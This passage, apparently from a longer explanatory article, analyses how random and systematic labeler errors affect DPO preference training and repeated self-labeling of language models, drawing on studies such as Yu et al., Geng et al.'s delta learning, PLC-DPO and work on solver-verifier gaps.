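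Even a perfect labeler can't choose a true answer when every candidate is false. Generating more candidates can help if the model is sometimes right. If 5% of its readings of a clock are correct and each attempt is independent, ten attempts include at least one correct reading 40% of the time, and fifty attempts do 92% of the time. But if the model misreads the clock the same way each time, more attempts won't produce a correct reading.

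### Random mistakes and repeated ones

A wrong label pushes the model in the wrong direction, so it cancels out a correct one. To see how much is left, let *m* measure how strongly training has made the model favor the better answer in a pair. (It is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, with the truly better answer as the winner.) A correct label pushes *m* up with weight σ(−*m*), and a swapped label pushes it down with weight σ(*m*). If a random share *e* of the labels are swapped, the average push is

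$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-m) - e\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - e$$

At the start of training *m* is 0 and σ(−*m*) is 0.5, so the push is 0.5 − *e*, compared with 0.5 if every label were correct. Random mistakes therefore multiply the push by 1 − 2*e*. It keeps 80% of its strength if 10% of the labels are wrong, 60% if 20% are wrong, and none if half are wrong.

Training would eventually settle where σ(−*m*) equals *e*, because the push is zero there. With 20% of labels swapped and β = 0.1, the odds of the better answer against the worse one would have grown by a factor of (0.8/0.2)<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, by that point. Random mistakes therefore slow training and stop it earlier, but they reverse it only if they affect more than half of the labels.

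Developers can compensate for the labeler's errors with more data. Errors shrink the signal while the random scatter between pairs stays about the same, so the number of pairs needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)<sup>2</sup>, where *e* is the error rate. An error rate of 20% requires about three times as many pairs, and 40% requires 25 times as many. This assumes that the model learns something common to many pairs, so that the correct labels can outweigh the swapped ones. A model that sees a small dataset many times may instead memorize each label, including the wrong ones.

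Systematic errors are worse than random ones even when they are no more frequent, and the overall error rate doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose two labelers are each wrong about 10% of pairs. One makes its mistakes at random, so the model gets 80% of the signal on every subject. The other is wrong about every pair involving clocks, which make up a tenth of the pairs, and right about the rest. For clocks, *e* is 1 and the factor 1 − 2*e* is −1, so the model gets the full signal in the wrong direction. More data would improve how a model trained with the first labeler reads clocks, but would make one trained with the second more firmly wrong.

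### Better labels and better models

Yu and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison between the quality of labels and the results of training. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on preference pairs from four sources and had people check samples of the pairs:

| Source of the labels | People agreed with the label | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
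| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, judging single claims | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| OmniLMM (12B), judging single claims | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, grading whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4V, existing dataset | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |

Among the three sets of labels from open models, higher agreement goes with fewer hallucinations, but the relation is steeper than the simple formula predicts. If every disagreement were a swapped label, the worst labels, with 66.7% agreement, would keep a third of the signal and should have produced more than a third of the improvement that the best labels did. They produced an improvement of 1.4 points, compared with 33.9 for the best labels.

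Training on labels that people mostly agreed with probably achieved so little because of how Yu and colleagues count agreement. A person agrees with a label if the preferred answer is better than the other one or just as good, so ties always count in the labeler's favor. Suppose that a third of the pairs are ties. A labeler that tossed a coin would then reach 66.7%, by getting all of the ties and half of the rest. On the pairs that do have a better answer, the three error rates would be 5%, 15% and 50%, so the worst labels would be no better than chance. The one-third share is an assumption, but some such share would explain the weak result.

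The agreement figures are also less precise than they look. All three figures for the open models are multiples of one thirtieth, so each could come from as few as 30 pairs. The difference between 96.7% and 90.0% would then be two pairs.

The GPT-4V labels don't fit the pattern. People agreed with them slightly more often than with OmniLMM's, yet the model trained on them hallucinated more, and its AMBER accuracy fell below its starting level. The number of training examples was the same, but several models had written the answers in the GPT-4V dataset, and GPT-4V had judged them on helpfulness and ethics as well as on faithfulness to the picture. LLaVA may therefore learn little about its own false claims from these labels, even when they are correct by those standards.

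### Half of the gain without a labeler?

The random-selection test by He and colleagues seems to suggest that the labeler's judgment matters less than all this implies. When replacement claims were chosen at random, the share of answers with an invented object still fell from 53.6% to 29.7%, half the reduction from the labeler's choices. AMBER accuracy rose by 5.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the labeler's choices.

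The meaning of this result depends on how the random pairs were labeled. The paper states that random candidates replaced the claims in both descriptions and that the other steps were unchanged, but it does not explain how the method then decided which description to prefer.

Chance may have decided this too. If so, half of the informative labels would be wrong, and the average signal would be zero. Both descriptions would also come from the same rewriting step, so neither would have an advantage in style. A 24-point drop would then have to be a side effect of the training, such as shorter descriptions.

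The other possibility is that the labeler's scores still decided which of the two random versions was better. The test would then compare using the labeler to pick the best and worst candidates with using it only to rank two random ones. Random pairs should give a smaller gain, because both candidates are often true or both false. This reading fits better with other experiments, in which training on pairs without a real difference produces no gain. The test therefore shows that the choice of candidates matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence that half of the gain needs no labeler.

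Choosing the extremes isn't always best, however. The schedule of increasingly hard pairs used by He and colleagues should produce more wrong labels, but it improved the trained model. On RefoMB questions about quantities, where the untrained model scored 16.7%, the schedule added 20.8 points to the simpler method's score. On spatial relations, where the untrained model scored 14.3%, it added 35.7 points. The percentages fit totals of 24 and 14 questions, so each gain may amount to five answers. The labeler was the 34B model, which probably labels close calls better than LLaVA-1.5-7B would.

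### How a model can overtake its labeler

A model can end up hallucinating less than its labeler, even if wrong labels limit what it can learn. The 7B model that Yu and colleagues trained invented objects in 10.5% of its descriptions, compared with 12.6% for its 34B labeler. When people checked 146 answers from each, they found hallucinations in 65 of the smaller model's and 78 of the labeler's.

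The labeler stayed ahead at judging claims. It answered 81.4% of AMBER's yes-or-no questions correctly, against 76.8% for the model it had trained.

The smaller model could overtake the labeler in writing partly because the labeler had the easier job, and partly because DPO learns from the difference between two answers, neither of which has to be very good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by training on pairs where even the preferred answer is no better than what the model already writes, as long as it is better than the rejected one. The "delta" is this difference in quality.

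Their simplest experiment uses bold section headings, which a program can count. Llama-3.2-3B put 5.9 of them in an average answer. The researchers then trained it on answers with fewer headings than that:

| Training | Headings per answer afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
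| DPO, three headings in both answers | 6.1 |

A model trained to imitate responses with three headings moves toward three, while a model trained to prefer three headings to two learns that more is better and uses far more than any example in its training data. In the last two rows, which are the controls, pairs without a difference changed almost nothing and reversed pairs made the model worse, so the improvement came from the difference within each pair and not from DPO itself.

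The effect was much smaller for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of its 3B sibling, and its average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it on the reversed pairs lowered the score to 63.2, and training it to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. No labeler judged these answers. The researchers used the size of the model that wrote each answer as the label, even though the smaller model must sometimes have written the better one.

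They then applied the same method at a larger scale, to a model called Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The preferred answers came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and the rejected ones came from a version half that size. The average score on eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Using Tülu's original preference data instead raised it to 63.0. For that data, GPT-4o had graded answers by much larger models, at a cost of about $10,000.

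This experiment also shows how much label noise preference training can tolerate. When GPT-4o labeled the small models' answers, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, no better than the rule. GPT-4o's better labels did make the model more truthful, with a score of 62.4 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, compared with 57.7 for the size rule. But neither set of labels taught the model many facts. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts, both trained versions scored only about two points above the untrained model's 29.6.

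Geng and colleagues also analyze a much simpler kind of model, to find out when such training works. The model sorts points into two groups and amounts to an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The closer its arrow lies to the ideal one, the more points it sorts correctly. Two teachers, which are also arrows, provide the preferred and rejected labels, and training moves the student toward the first teacher and away from the second. Both teachers may point well away from the ideal, but if the first is closer to it, the difference between them still has a part that points the right way. The student improves if

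$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

α is the cosine of the angle between an arrow and the ideal one, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The subscripts stand for the chosen teacher (*c*), the rejected teacher (*r*) and the student (0). The last term, *s*, measures how much the student's errors overlap with the difference between the teachers' errors.

Suppose the student sorts 80% of points correctly (α<sub>0</sub> = 0.8) and the teachers sort 67% and 60% correctly (0.5 and 0.3). The left side is 0.072, so the student improves as long as *s* is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors hardly overlap, so *s* is close to zero and most pairs of weak teachers can improve a stronger student. But if the chosen teacher makes exactly the same kind of error as the student and the rejected teacher's errors are unrelated, *s* is about 0.52 and training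 makes the student worse.

Self-labeling is closer to the second case than to the first. The analysis covers two separate teachers, not a model that ranks its own claims, but the danger is the same: when the labeler shares the student's errors, those errors end up in the preferred answers. If the student's typical errors appear in the rejected answers instead, *s* is negative and training helps more than it would with unrelated errors. He and colleagues aim for this by building rejected descriptions from the model's own worst claims, and their success depends on the labeler identifying those claims as bad.

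In the experiment with headings, the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading because nothing in the pairs showed where to stop. A model that learns to prefer descriptions with slightly fewer doubtful objects may likewise start leaving out real ones. This could partly explain why coverage kept falling as Lim and colleagues added training pairs, although they did not test this.

To go beyond its training data, a model also needs a general trend it can extend, such as mentioning fewer doubtful objects, which it can take further than its examples do. Most single facts involve no such trend. A model that learns to prefer Melbourne to Sydney as the capital of Australia is no closer to answering Canberra, so for such facts the true answer has to be among the candidates.

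### Repairing labels during training

Some methods try to limit the damage from wrong labels during training. Many assume a single error rate for the whole dataset and soften every label accordingly, or they discard suspicious pairs. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead handles each pair separately, keeping the label, reversing it or treating the pair as a tie.

Their evidence is the model's own opinion. After a short period of ordinary DPO, the method checks how strongly the model in training has come to favor the answer marked as preferred, compared with the reference model. It subtracts the recent average over all pairs and divides by their recent spread. The result, *z*, is positive if the model agrees with the label more than usual and negative if it agrees less. Three weights follow from it:

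$$q_{\text{keep}} \propto e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{reverse}} \propto e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

The constants τ<sub>1</sub> and τ<sub>2</sub> set how sharply the weights change, and the full formula multiplies each weight by a starting preference. If both constants are 1 and the starting preferences are equal, a pair with *z* = −2 gets a weight of 0.96 for reversing the label. A pair with *z* = 0 gets one third for each option, and the method falls back on ordinary DPO because there is no clear evidence. The loss for a tie discourages the model from strongly favoring either answer. This would suit a pair of equally wrong clock times, or two true claims that the method grouped by mistake.

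To test the method, Cho and colleagues randomly swapped the labels of 5% to 30% of the pairs and trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unswapped data. Their model won 66.9% of the comparisons with 5% of the labels swapped and 61.9% with 30% swapped. ROPO, the best of the five rival methods, won 55.6% and 56.9%. The test used only 80 prompts, and the win rate varied by about seven points between runs in a related experiment, so the differences between noise levels mean little. The advantage over the rivals is more convincing because it appears at every noise level.

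The method finds swapped labels only some of the time. With 20% of the labels swapped, it gave reversing an average weight of 0.47 on swapped pairs and 0.20 on the others. It gave a random swapped pair a higher weight than a random untouched one 73% of the time. Reversing still helped, as the average win rate on four tests fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without it.

Such a method can find random swaps because the model learns enough from the correct labels to identify the wrong ones. A systematic error provides no such contrast. If the labeler misreads every clock with two similar hands, the model learns the same misreading from the first pairs, the later pairs agree with it, and the method keeps them all. If the labeler gets one such clock right by accident, that label contradicts what the model has learned, and the method may reverse it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can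 mislead when the model in training and the reference model share systematic errors. When the reference model is also the labeler, the labels contain those errors too.

Their tests also measured general answer quality, mostly using a reward model, rather than the number of false claims. It is therefore unknown how much the method would reduce hallucinations, even if the label errors were random.

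A simpler way to reduce the labeler's errors is to ask it several times. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each of its solutions repeatedly. They kept a solution as a good or bad example only if a large enough share of the verdicts agreed. Stricter thresholds made the remaining labels more accurate but left fewer training pairs. This method filters out verdicts that vary from one attempt to the next, but it can't catch a misreading that the model repeats every time.

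### Why further rounds bring less

A model that has improved by training on its own labels could write new candidates, judge them and train again. If the labeler's mistakes were random and fresh each time, this would work very well. Take the labeler from the first row of the opening table, which accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and suppose that after each round the model writes claims in the same proportions as those it accepted. The odds that a claim is true would then grow by a factor of 4.5 per round. Now suppose that the same labeler makes the same mistakes every time, so that it always rejects a certain tenth of the true claims and always accepts a certain fifth of the false ones:

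| Share of true claims | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh mistakes each round | 60% | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| The same mistakes each round | 60% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The first round looks the same in both cases. In the second case, that round removes every false claim that the labeler can recognize, along with the true claims that it always rejects. The labeler then accepts every remaining claim, although 13% of the claims are still wrong.

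Real models behave more like the second row. Song and colleagues ran four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, through repeated rounds on grade-school math. The generation–verification gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the largest model as in the smallest. When the 7B model judged its answers by the probability of the word "Correct", the gap nearly vanished after one round.

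In the first round, the 7B and 14B models became more accurate than the answers they had trained on because they had learned to put their answers in the required format, so some of the improvement did not come from better math.

The models also lost variety. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of *k* answers to a question was right. This rose from round to round for small *k* but fell for large *k*, which means that for some questions the models had stopped producing right answers they used to find occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognize rare right answers and settled on wrong ones. This is a particular problem for self-correction because the candidates come from differences between a model's own answers. If a model gives the same clock time in all ten descriptions, the next round has no other time to choose.

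It could also be the writing that runs out, if a model has no better answers left to offer. Qi and colleagues' experiments make it possible to separate the two causes. They used logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, where a program can check every solution. Gemma 3 4B trained with DPO on puzzles with two or three people and then took a test with up to eight. At each stage, the researchers compared a round of training on the model's own labels with a round on true labels:

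| Starting point | Accuracy at that point | After a round with its own labels | After a round with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| After one self-labeled round | 40.7% | 43.3% | 53.2% |
| After two self-labeled rounds | 43.3% | 44.1% | 52.6% |

In the third round, the model's own labels added less than a point, and only with the best of several voting thresholds. Two of the other thresholds left the model worse than before. True labels added more than nine points to the same starting model. Evidently, the model was still writing solutions it could learn from but was held back by its ability to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The second self-labeled round also didn't help prepare the model for true labels, which led to about the same accuracy with or without that round.

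The size of the model made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 rose only from 7.8% to 8.4% after a round of training on its own labels, and Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs to solve roughly 30% of these puzzles before its judgments do more good than harm. The 12-billion-parameter version reached 52.8% when it criticized and revised its solutions over several turns before training, nearly matching the 53.6% from training on true labels. But this took a lot of computation, and a careful reader can check solutions to these puzzles step by step, which isn't possible for a claim about a singer's birthplace.

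A mathematical model of this process comes from Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. It tracks two quantities over time. *U<sub>s</sub>* is the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, based on how improbable it finds them. *U<sub>v</sub>* is the same for the answers it selects as the best of several. The gap between them is *G*, and the model assumes that both quantities fall faster the further *G* is above some floor *G*<sub>∞</sub>:

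$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha k\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta k\,(G - G_\infty)$$

The constants α and β are the rates at which ordinary and selected answers improve, and *k* sets the overall speed. (This α has nothing to do with the cosines above.) If ordinary answers improve faster, so that α is larger than β, the gap closes along an exponential curve:

$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

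Over the whole process, *U<sub>s</sub>* falls by α/(α − β) times the difference between the starting gap *G*<sub>0</sub> and the floor. If α is twice β, for example, the total improvement is twice that difference. A model with a larger starting gap can therefore improve more, but extra rounds can't take it past this limit. The labeler may also improve during the process, which a positive β represents. Qi and colleagues saw this in Gemma 3 4B, which judged its own solutions more accurately after one round of training. But the gains still end if the model's writing catches up with its judging.

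For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the exponential curve explains over 90% of the variation in uncertainty across ten rounds of training. This supports the theory only modestly, because many processes that level off would fit such a curve. Using uncertainty as the measure is a bigger problem for factual claims. Accuracy rose as uncertainty fell on math problems, but a model that always wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia is already certain, so this measure would show no room for improvement.

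The same researchers also tried adding outside information by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On a set of hard math problems, this raised the final accuracy of Phi-4-mini from 45.1% to 46.2% and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 49.2% to 52.5%. On grade-school problems, it made almost no difference to Phi-4-mini and slightly lowered Llama's accuracy. Both models had already reached about 89% on those problems by training on their own answers, close to DeepSeek-V3's 91%, so the larger model's answers could add little. The timing of the outside answers mattered less, with results differing by at most 2.2 points whether the researchers added them in the first round, in the eighth or evenly throughout.
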